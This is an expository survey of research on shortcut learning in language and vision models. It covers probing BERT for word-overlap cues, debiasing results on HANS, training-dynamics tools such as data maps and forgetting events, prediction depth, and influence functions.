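A rising HANS score could mean that BERT has lost the overlap cue, or that it has kept the cue but something else now outweighs it. To see whether the cue is still there, researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a sentence pair contains the cue using only the model's internal representation of that pair. Probing accuracy is the share of new pairs that the probe classifies correctly.

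Besides their probe for full word overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov built a subsequence probe and a negation probe. The subsequence probe predicts whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the negation probe predicts whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words. Half of the pairs in each probing dataset have the cue, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a probe with enough data can learn things that the representation does not make easy to find. Voita and Titov (2020) give an example from an older language model in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. On one layer, a probe scored 93.7% at predicting parts of speech and 96.3% at predicting tags randomly assigned to each word, which it could only memorise word by word.

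They propose measuring description length instead, as Shinoda and colleagues did for shortcuts. Here it is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The first small block of labels, $B_1$, costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ possible labels. For each later block, a probe trained on everything sent so far predicts the labels, and better predictions mean fewer bits:

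$$L=|B_1|\log_2 K+\sum_{j\ge 2}\;\sum_{k\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{P_j(k)},\qquad C=\frac{n\log_2 K}{L}.$$

Here $P_j(k)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label of example $k$. The compression score $C$ is the number of bits needed to send all $n$ labels without a probe, divided by $L$. A probe that needs only a few examples to find the cue gets a high score. In the example above, sending the real parts of speech took 173 kilobits and sending the random tags took 302, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags. For the 18,542 MNLI training pairs in the overlap dataset, a compression of 3.2 means that the labels take about 5,800 bits instead of 18,542.

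### Why a readable cue may not matter to the model

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models on MNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the researchers started from random ones, the accuracy for models trained on ordinary pairs fell to about 61%.

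Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to detect a cue may also use features of the main task, even when the cue's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen because the extra features can enlarge the margin on the hardest examples, and training favours large margins.

In MNLI this effect could be large. About 89% of the pairs with full overlap are entailed, compared with about a third of the other pairs. A probe that could extract only the correct label, and predicted "overlap" for every entailed pair, would be right on 89% of the overlap pairs and 67% of the others, or 78% of a balanced set. An overlap probe could therefore become more accurate during fine-tuning just because BERT was learning the task. To check for this, Mendelson and Belinkov probed within each label separately,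 so that the label could not help the probe, and found the same trends.

A more direct test is to remove the cue from the representation and see whether the predictions change. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys such experiments, some of which found that models did not use what the probes had detected. Kumar and colleagues show that the removal can also delete task features, because it relies on a probe to locate the cue. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to form hypotheses about what a model uses, then testing those hypotheses by intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read.

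### How encoding changes during fine-tuning

Mendelson and Belinkov probed BERT with random weights, after pretraining, and after three-way classification training on MNLI:

| Model | Overlap: accuracy | Overlap: compression | Subsequence: accuracy | Subsequence: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 59.7% | 1.4 | 64.9% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained | 77.4% | 1.9 | 80.9% | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 88.8% | 3.2 | 91.3% | 3.2 |

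BERT thus encodes overlap to some extent before it sees any MNLI labels, and fine-tuning makes it easier to extract. But compression fell during fine-tuning for eight of nine linguistic properties, including verb tense, which means they became harder to extract.

The features a model encodes before training may influence which features it learns. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments with images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks usually learned to represent the feature that was easier to decode with a linear probe before training.

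*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, by Lyu, Li and colleagues, provides the most direct record of how the encoding of shortcut features changes over time. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five epochs and measured probing accuracy for overlap, subsequence and negation words at different epochs. The accuracies changed during training, and the pattern differed between the three cues.

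Lyu and colleagues conclude that the cues' influence on predictions changes too, but probing accuracy measures only how well the model encodes the cues. Some of the measured change may also be noise. Mendelson and Belinkov's MNLI test sets contain 464 pairs for overlap and 154 for subsequence, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 1.4 and 2.4 points, respectively.

Their figures for finished models show how loosely encoding and reliance are connected:

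| Training method | Overlap probe | Subsequence probe | Negation probe | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.84% | 90.91% | 85.35% | 61.22% |
| Reweighting | 90.39% | 92.21% | 87.06% | 66.18% |
| Product of experts | 92.41% | 94.10% | 86.70% | 67.27% |
| Confidence regularisation | 93.28% | 94.54% | 89.24% | 64.89% |
| Lyu and colleagues' method | 85.35% | 88.96% | 80.31% | 68.30% |

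The three standard debiasing methods in the middle rows made all the cues easier to read and still improved the HANS score. Lyu and colleagues' own method, which pushes apart the representations of pairs that share a bias but differ in label, made the cues harder to read and improved HANS the most. A model can therefore come to rely less on the cues while encoding them either more or less strongly.

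When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one debiasing method, compression rose further. They report that methods that improve robustness more also tend to make the cue easier to read. Across seven combinations of cue and dataset, the correlation between the two effects was positive in six, between 0.29 and 0.76, and negative ($-0.26$) for negation words on MNLI. But each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and none would pass the usual 5% significance test on its own. The evidence that debiasing often makes cues easier to read is stronger than the evidence that this effect grows with robustness.

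### More data or more steps?

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, probed for the task label instead of the cue. They fine-tuned a larger version of BERT to distinguish entailment from contradiction, using between 25 and 16,000 MNLI examples. They then trained two probes, one for MNLI pairs and one for HANS pairs, to read the correct answer from the model's second-to-last layer. They use the gap between the two probes' accuracies to measure reliance on shortcuts.

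Each model trained for five epochs in batches of eight, which determines the number of updates in the second column:

| Fine-tuning examples | Updates | MNLI probe | HANS probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.58 | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 625 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

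Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the shortcuts are absent after pretraining and that reliance on them grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. The gap opens between 1,000 and 8,000 examples but does not widen after that. At 8,000 examples, it exists mainly because the HANS probe's score drops from 0.70 to 0.58. The researchers saw this drop repeatedly and cannot fully explain it. The drop was smaller in the last layer.

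The number of updates grows with the number of examples, so the table does not separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of 1,000 examples for 5,000 updates would help distinguish them. These are also separate models, not checkpoints of one run, and the 100 BERT runs on MNLI show how much such models can differ by chance.

The gap is also an indirect measure of reliance, because the HANS probe is trained on HANS labels and can find the right answer from information that the model doesn't use in its predictions. With 16,000 examples, the probe reached 0.72 while the model's predictions on HANS stayed near chance. As with the image networks whose earlier layers still provided core features, the model had some of the information it needed but did not use it in its output.

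One comparison keeps the number of updates fixed. After another model was fine-tuned on 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS examples, both probes scored 0.83, so changing the data was enough to remove the gap. Half of those examples came from the same templates as the test pairs, so it is less clear how far the improvement would extend to other sentences.

### Tracking which words matter

Attribution methods, unlike probes, estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction, usually from the gradient of the model's output with respect to that word's representation. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du et al., 2021) uses these methods to argue that models pick up shortcut words very early in fine-tuning.

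One study gave each training example a shortcut score, which was higher if the most influential words were among the 5% most strongly associated with a label, and if the attributions after the first epoch resembled those of the final model. The study then trained BERT on the higher-scoring half of MNLI and then on the lower-scoring half, measuring validation accuracy ten times within the first epoch. Accuracy rose during the first half and fell during the second.

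This is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it seems. The score favours examples whose attributions settled by the end of the first epoch, so using it to show that such examples come first is partly circular. Ordinary training also mixes the examples, whereas here the researchers imposed the order. They also kept BERT's weights fixed throughout the first epoch, so only the classifier on top of it was learning.

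A more recent proposal is to follow attributions from epoch to epoch. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small language models for five epochs on film-review sentiment and on matching questions to answers. After each epoch he ranked the words of 500 validation examples by attribution. The "drift" $D_t$ is 1 minus the average rank correlation between epochs $t-1$ and $t$. The stabilization point is the first epoch $t$ at which

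$$\frac{D_t+D_{t+1}}{2}\le \mathrm{median}(D_2,\dots,D_5).$$

The stabilisation epoch was epoch 3 in every run, which Dhayalkar interprets as early stabilisation of the evidence behind the predictions. But the definition gives epoch 3 whenever drift falls steadily over the four measurements. The median of four falling values is the average of the middle two, $(D_3+D_4)/2$. The average for epoch 2, $(D_2+D_3)/2$, is above this median, and the average for epoch 3 equals it. In a ten-epoch run with steadily falling drift, the same rule would give epoch 6. The result is consistent with attributions changing less with each epoch, but it does not show when they became stable.

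Dhayalkar also planted a shortcut by giving each training example an 80% chance of receiving an added word that revealed its label. In a representative run, the planted word's share of the total attribution peaked around epoch 3. This share can fall when other words gain influence, even if the planted word's effect is unchanged. None of the validation examples contained the planted word, so the experiment did not measure how often the word would override the correct answer. Planting the word did reduce what the models learned from the rest of the text. On the question task, one model's best accuracy was 84.6% with the planted word in training and 88.9% without it.

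### Changing the weights or the data

Researchers can also intervene after fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) took three instruction-tuned language models, a newer kind trained to follow requests, and subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. They then split the difference into components ordered by size and deleted the smallest ones. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The result shows that part of what fine-tuning added was responsible for the shortcut, but not when the model learned that part, because a component's size does not indicate when it was learned.

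To find out why HANS accuracy rises at all, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the MNLI training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and fine-tuned the models on the rest. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full word overlap in MNLI, while McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently. HANS accuracy fell as more pairs were removed. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples had no such effect.

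If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, it amounts to about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so pairs with only partial overlap seem to help too. The experiment makes it unlikely that pretraining or longer fine-tuning can improve HANS accuracy much without conflicting examples. But the researchers removed the pairs before training began and compared the models after it ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether those pairs matter mainly in the first few epochs or during the later rise.

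## Tracking individual examples through training

A HANS score or a probe's accuracy is an average over many sentence pairs, so it can't show which training examples a model learned from, or when. To find out, researchers can run the model on every training example after each epoch and record the probability it gives to the correct label, the loss, the margin, and whether its answer is right.

If a model learns the shortcut first, the probability it assigns to the correct label should rise early on aligned examples but stay low on conflicting ones until it learns the core feature. Several methods try to use this pattern to find conflicting examples from how their probabilities change during training, without knowing the shortcut in advance.

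### Forgotten examples

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a change from a correct to an incorrect answer on a training example. The study found that networks forget some examples often and others never, and that different architectures tend to forget the same examples.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, examined whether these examples are the conflicting ones. They call an example forgettable if the model forgets it at least once or never learns it. Of the 392,703 training examples in MNLI, 63,390 were forgettable for a simple model that averages the words in each sentence, and 17,748 were forgettable for BERT. The table compares two cues in these groups. Overlap is the number of words the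 two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| MNLI examples | Overlap: entailed pairs | Overlap: other pairs | Negative word: contradictions | Negative word: other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| Forgettable for word-averaging model | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Forgettable for BERT | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.2% | 12.3% |

In the full dataset, each cue points to a label. Among the forgettable examples, the cues are almost useless for predicting the label, so this group must contain far more conflicting examples than a random sample would. But it can't consist mainly of conflicting examples, because each cue would then point strongly away from its usual label.

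Fine-tuning BERT further on the word-averaging model's forgettable examples raised its accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.4% to 83.1%. Using the same number of random examples instead raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%.

However, a forgetting count contains little information about timing. Most forgettable examples were either never learned or forgotten only once, and the count doesn't record the epoch in which an example was forgotten.

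### The data map and the order of events

The best-known summary of such logs is the data map, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dataset Cartography*. If $p_e$ is the probability of the correct label after epoch $e$, and training lasts $E$ epochs, each example has two coordinates:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

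The mean $\hat\mu$ is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ is its variability. Examples with low variability are "easy to learn" if their confidence is high and "hard to learn" if it is low. Examples with high variability are "ambiguous". The great majority of SNLI examples are easy to learn for RoBERTa.

Neither coordinate depends on the order of the epochs. An example whose probabilities over five epochs are 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 has the same confidence (0.48) and variability (0.34) as one with those values in reverse, although the model learned the first example and forgot the second. The fraction of epochs with a correct answer, which Swayamdipta and colleagues call correctness, is also the same for both (two out of five, if there are two labels).

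The difference matters for the question of when an example affected training. Under logistic loss with two labels, an example's pull on the weights, $1/(1+e^m)$, is simply 1 minus the probability of the correct label:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the rising example | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.60 |
| Pull of the falling example | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.60 |

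Confidence determines the total pull but not its timing. The rising example exerts 67% of its pull in the first two epochs, and the falling one only 10%. (How this pull changes a particular feature depends on the direction of the gradient, which the log doesn't contain.)

Shortcut learning could produce both histories. The probability a model gives the correct label on a conflicting example would rise if the model got the example wrong until it learned the core feature. It would fall if a pretrained model first classified the example correctly from general knowledge and then picked up the shortcut. Both examples would be ambiguous on the map.

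### Maps of shorter periods

One way to recover the timing is to calculate the coordinates over a few epochs at a time. *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (2023) measures the standard deviation of the predictions in a sliding window of successive epochs, then averages it over the whole of training. The windows contain what is needed, but the averaging removes it again. With windows of three epochs, and the slightly different formula for the standard deviation that is usual for small samples, the two examples look like this:

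| Window | Rising: confidence | Rising: variability | Falling: confidence | Falling: variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs 1–3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Epochs 2–4 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Epochs 3–5 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Averaged over the windows, variability is 0.26 for both. Only the separate rows show that the examples moved in opposite directions.

*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an example's position on a map depends on how much of training the map covers. It compares maps of ImageNet examples covering the first 60 epochs and all 90. Examples tended to start in the hard region, move through the ambiguous one and end up in the easy one. Those that seemed most uncertain at epoch 60 had often moved towards the easy region by epoch 90. An "ambiguous"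 example is therefore often one the model happens to be learning during the period covered by the map.

Cho and colleagues also prove that such a ranking can reverse in a linear classifier trained on two examples. The example with the larger input has more variable predictions at first, but the example with the smaller input overtakes it later. Their own score multiplies each window's standard deviation by 1 minus its mean, which favours examples that are not yet well learned. It then averages the results over windows, so here too a sequence and its reverse get the same score. This doesn't matter for the score's purpose, which is to choose examples that can be left out of training.

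Another option is to classify each example by its whole training history. *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2025) uses six categories for ten-epoch training runs: always correct, learned by epoch 5, learned later, forgotten and relearned once, forgotten more than once, and unlearned. The last category includes examples that the model gets right at first and then wrong for the rest of training. The rising example above would count as learned and the falling one as unlearned.

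In Vassef and colleagues' map of a Persian dataset, late-learned examples were spread over the hard and ambiguous regions, and forgotten examples appeared in all three regions (easy, hard and ambiguous), so examples in the same region can have quite different training histories. They describe confidence as the average of the model's highest probability rather than its probability for the correct label. This would be a poor measure for studying shortcuts, because an example that conflicts with the shortcut would look easy if the model always got it wrong confidently.

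Logging once per epoch may also be too infrequent. With batches of 32, an epoch of MNLI takes about 12,300 updates, but Shinoda and colleagues' question-answering models learned a shortcut within a few hundred. By the first log entry, a model might already have learned the shortcut and begun to correct it. More frequent logging would help, but it takes more computation. A window of three or four values also gives only a rough standard deviation.

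### How many layers an example needs

Difficulty can also be measured inside the network. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs to classify an input. At each layer, they find the training examples whose representations are closest to the input's and take the most common label among them. If $f_k(x)$ is the answer at layer $k$, the depth is the first layer after which the answer stops changing:

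$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\min\{k : f_k(x)=f_i(x)\ \text{for all}\ i>k\}.$$

This formula doesn't use the correct label, so if a network relies on a shortcut it detects in an early layer, a conflicting example can have a low depth even though the network's answer is wrong. Low depth could therefore indicate that the network uses a simple cue, but it can't separate aligned from conflicting examples as loss might.

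Murali and colleagues argue that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. They tested this with images made of two parts, one containing the shortcut and the other the core feature. Both parts always predicted the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images, then blanked out the shortcut. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

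| Shortcut | Core feature | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Plane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Plane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Plane or car (6.8) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.8% |

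The pattern matches gradient starvation, in which the network learns the easier feature and little gradient remains for the other. The last row is less clear, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs. That pair also has the smallest difference in depth, so the boundary between harmless and harmful shortcuts may not be sharp.

The rule is less certain when the core feature is hard to see or some labels are wrong, because a harder shortcut could still help the network on examples where the core feature fails. The test would also miss a weak remaining influence, since Murali and colleagues removed the shortcut and did not make it conflict with the core feature.

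Their most realistic example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A network trained to detect the condition in X-rays had an AUC of 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both cases. (AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Average depth was 53 in the data with drains and 75 in the data without. Patients with a drain may differ in other ways, such as how visible the condition is, but both results are consistent with the network using the drain as an easy cue.

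After one epoch, the distribution of depths already had three peaks, at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed for the rest of training. The third grew as the network settled on answers for examples that previously had no clear depth. Heat maps of the image areas that affected the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. This suggests that the network learned the shortcut within one epoch and kept it while learning to classify other images with deeper features. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a peak can keep its height while the examples in it change.

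### Easy for good or bad reasons

Even if shortcuts make examples easy, an easy example does not necessarily contain a shortcut. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2024) come close to assuming that it does in *How Hard is this Test Set?*, where they use training logs to build harder NLI test sets. They trained one RoBERTa model on the test set and another on only its hypotheses, for five epochs each. For every example, they recorded each model's confidence, variability, correctness and average margin. They then clustered the examples into three groups using these eight measures and ranked the groups by the first model's confidence.

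They then tested models trained on the ordinary training data. In FEVER, the third dataset, the task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim.

| Dataset | Group | Share of test set | Accuracy, both sentences | Accuracy, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Easy | 70% | 97% | 82% |
| SNLI | Ambiguous | 17% | 89% | 46% |
| SNLI | Hard | 12% | 56% | 38% |
| MNLI | Easy | 75% | 94% | 67% |
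| MNLI | Ambiguous | 14% | 75% | 43% |
| MNLI | Hard | 10% | 53% | 39% |
| FEVER | Easy | 50% | 95% | 43% |
| FEVER | Ambiguous | 24% | 88% | 49% |
| FEVER | Hard | 25% | 29% | 16% |

On SNLI and MNLI, the hypothesis alone predicts the label well for easy examples but hardly better than chance for hard ones. Part of this difference comes from how the groups were formed, because half of the measures used came from a hypothesis-only model. Cosma and colleagues also found that word overlap, negation and similar cues did not differ significantly between labels in the hard groups. But for SNLI and MNLI, those groups contain only about 1,000 to 1,200 examples each, so a moderate difference would be harder to detect there than among the roughly 7,000 easy examples.

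The table also gives a minimum for the share of easy examples that are easy for some other reason. On MNLI's easy group, the full model was right 94% of the time and the hypothesis-only model 67%, so only the full model got at least 27% of these examples right. On SNLI the minimum is 15%. Some of these examples may contain a different shortcut, such as overlap, and others may just be simple. For example, "A brown dog plays in snow" follows from "A brown dog plays in a deep pile of snow", which would also be easy for a model that used the meaning of both sentences.

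FEVER seems to be an even better counterexample, with 95% accuracy on easy examples and only 43% from the hypothesis alone, and Cosma and colleagues take it to have fewer spurious correlations. But many of the easy examples could contain a shortcut that this test can't detect. In Cosma and colleagues' version of FEVER, the claim is the premise and the evidence is the hypothesis, so the hypothesis-only model is never given the claim. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on FEVER without the evidence, and found negative words in 16.4% of refuted claims but only 1.2% of the others.

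Easy examples can help a model learn a task as well as teach it shortcuts. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% of examples in WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of these with easy examples was enough for it to learn.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

An example that is hard to learn doesn't necessarily conflict with a shortcut, because it may be mislabelled. When Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained the model, the changed examples moved towards low confidence. They used this shift to train a simple detector and applied it to the original data, where it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples in the sample to be mislabelled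 or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the rest.

Examples that conflict with the shortcut and mislabelled examples can look the same in a training log, because the model keeps predicting a label other than the recorded one. The landbird species labelled "waterbird" in Waterbirds combine both problems. Debiasing methods that give extra weight to examples misclassified early in training will also amplify labelling errors.

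A wrong label doesn't always make an example hard, either. Cosma and colleagues found easy SNLI examples labelled as contradictions, such as "Woman running in a park while listening to music" paired with "A man cooking at home". They consider the label doubtful because the sentences are unrelated, but it is defensible under SNLI's instructions, since both sentences are supposed to describe the same photograph. Models learned to predict a contradiction for unrelated pairs, including those labelled neutral.

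The two kinds of hard example differ in whether learning them helps with new cases. A model can usually only memorise a random labelling error, but a conflicting example contains a core feature that also occurs elsewhere. The gain on HANS from training on forgettable examples shows that many of them were not labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on the most ambiguous third of MNLI and got 66.9% on a separate diagnostic test, compared with 65.3% for the hardest third and 65.0% for the full dataset. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the hardest examples containing more noise.

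### Separate scores for bird and background

Even with perfect labels, one number can't show whether an image is hard because of the bird or because of the background. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a theoretical reason why the background tends to dominate. They analyse very wide networks, whose kernel stays fixed, and assign strengths $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ to the shortcut and the core feature. If

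$$\beta_s(2q-1)>\beta_c,$$

then for some period at the start of training, every aligned example has an expected loss below $\log 2$ and every conflicting example a loss above it. ($\log 2$ is the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability.) At $q=0.9$ the factor $2q-1$ is 0.8, the same ratio as the initial pushes of 40 and 50 in the 100-example calculation. During this period, a common-looking gull on land has a higher loss than a very unusual gull over the sea.

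Fazla and Hashemi conclude that the shortcut's effect on such scores remains visible throughout training. Their theorem covers only the initial period, but a score that sums losses from the first epoch onwards would still include that period.

They therefore train two models. After each epoch, they give more weight to the examples on which the first model has the lowest loss, so it should become increasingly specialised in the shortcut. They then freeze it and add the logarithms of its probabilities to the second model's scores during training. The second model thus trains as if it had already learned the shortcut. Aligned examples change it little and conflicting examples change it a lot, so it has to learn features other than the shortcut. An example's shortcut score and core score are its average losses under the first and second models, respectively.

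To check the core score, Fazla and Hashemi compared it with the average loss of a model trained on the birds alone. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest core scores, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.918. This is weak evidence that they agree, because losses are positive, and two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated. If the 100 core scores were almost equal, 0.918 would only mean that the birds-only model's losses had a standard deviation of about 43% of their mean. A rank correlation would be a better test.

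The scores are useful for selecting data, which is stronger evidence. The table shows accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut with the lowest accuracy, after training on 10% of each dataset. The single score is EL2N, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label.

| Selected examples | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% |
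| Highest single score | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% |
| Two separate scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| Balanced using known groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, the single score does almost as well as the pair. Only about 240 training images are conflicting, and a selection of 480 can include all of them. On MetaShift, another photograph dataset, picking the images with the highest single score was much worse than picking at random. Presumably many of those images were hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, and separate scores should handle that case better.

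Both scores average over epochs, and the two models train one after the other, so the scores don't show when an ordinary network learns each feature. Fazla and Hashemi measured this more simply. While training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they recorded its outputs every few epochs for complete images of landbirds on land, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The response to the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than the response to the birds. Cut-out birds and empty backgrounds are unusual inputs for such a network, but this method tracks each feature separately over time.

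### Test images with planted variations

The predictions logged for a training example reflect both learning and memorisation. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by drawing data maps of test images, which the model never trains on. They made handwritten digits thinner or thicker, or added swellings or fractures, and trained networks on different mixtures. All the networks ended with an AUC of about 0.99, but their maps differed. Networks trained only on plain digits had more trouble with swellings and fractures than with changes in thickness. Adding swollen digits to the training data helped with every kind of variation, while adding thin digits helped mostly with thin digits.

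Data maps can therefore show differences that final scores hide. These variations were not shortcuts, though, because they were unrelated to the digit's label. The researchers' second dataset, of chest X-rays from two scanners, contained the closest thing to a shortcut. About 0.63% of the training images from the Philips scanner showed pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, so a network could treat signs of the Imaging Dynamics scanner as evidence against the condition.

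In the map for networks trained on all the images, three test images with pneumothorax stood out for their low confidence. All three came from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, yet networks trained only on images from the Philips scanner classified them better. One would expect this if the networks trained on the full dataset had learned to associate the Imaging Dynamics scanner with healthy patients.

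Three images are very few, and the AUC for this scanner rose only from 0.53 to 0.67, with standard deviations of about 0.1 over five training runs. But Sourget and colleagues also saw a clear separation between the scanners among the many healthy patients, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers needed both the map and the dataset's record of which scanner took each image to identify the scanner as the cause.

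## Estimating the effect of training examples at each stage

Data attribution estimates how the loss on an example $j$ would change if another example $i$, from the training set, were given more weight in training or removed. A training log records the model's output on an example, but not the example's effect on the model. For instance, a picture of a gull over the sea may be easy to classify throughout training and still make the network worse at recognising gulls on land.

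### The classical influence function

The standard tool comes from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* brought it to modern machine learning. If $w^*$ stands for the weights at the end of training, the influence of $i$ on $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,j)=-\nabla\ell_j(w^*)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*).$$

This is the rate at which the loss on $j$ changes as $i$ gets more weight in the training loss. A negative value means that $i$ helps with $j$. Removing $i$ has roughly the opposite effect.

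The last factor, $\nabla\ell_i$, is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which is large if the model gets the example badly wrong. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how steeply that loss rises in each direction around $w^*$. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* describes its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. The weights can move far in directions where the training loss is flat, but only a little where it is steep. The first factor, $\nabla\ell_j$, converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on $j$.

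In the one-weight model from the first section, with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples, the gradient at convergence is 0.95 for each conflicting example and −0.05 for each aligned one, and $H=100\times0.95\times0.05=4.75$. According to the formula, removing one conflicting example raises the shortcut weight by $0.95/4.75=0.20$. Retraining without that example raises it by $\ln(5/4)\approx0.22$. Removing an aligned example lowers the weight by about 0.011 by either method.

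All three factors depend only on the final weights, so each pair of examples gets a single value, and two copies of an example always get the same score. This is correct for the one-weight model, which converges to 2.94 regardless of the order of the examples.

A single influence value for each training example can still expose a shortcut in a finished model. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch planted in the training images, and then misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. A heat map of the test image couldn't reveal the reason, because the patch was not there. The most influential training image was a sheep, and a map of the pixels that mattered in it highlighted the patch. But this doesn't show when in training the patched images had their effect.

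### Why the formula breaks down in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the training loss has one minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that many combinations of weights fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions, $H$ has no inverse, and the formula is undefined. The usual fix, called damping, is to add a constant to the diagonal of $H$, which amounts to penalizing movement away from the current weights.

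For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects closely matched those of retraining. For neural networks they often don't. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes. Two are ordinary approximation errors, from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving the equations inexactly. The other three were much more important:

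- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while the formula describes changes near the current one.
- Damping keeps the weights closer to their current values than retraining would.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining from its final weights also trains the model for longer, which changes it even if the removed example had no effect.

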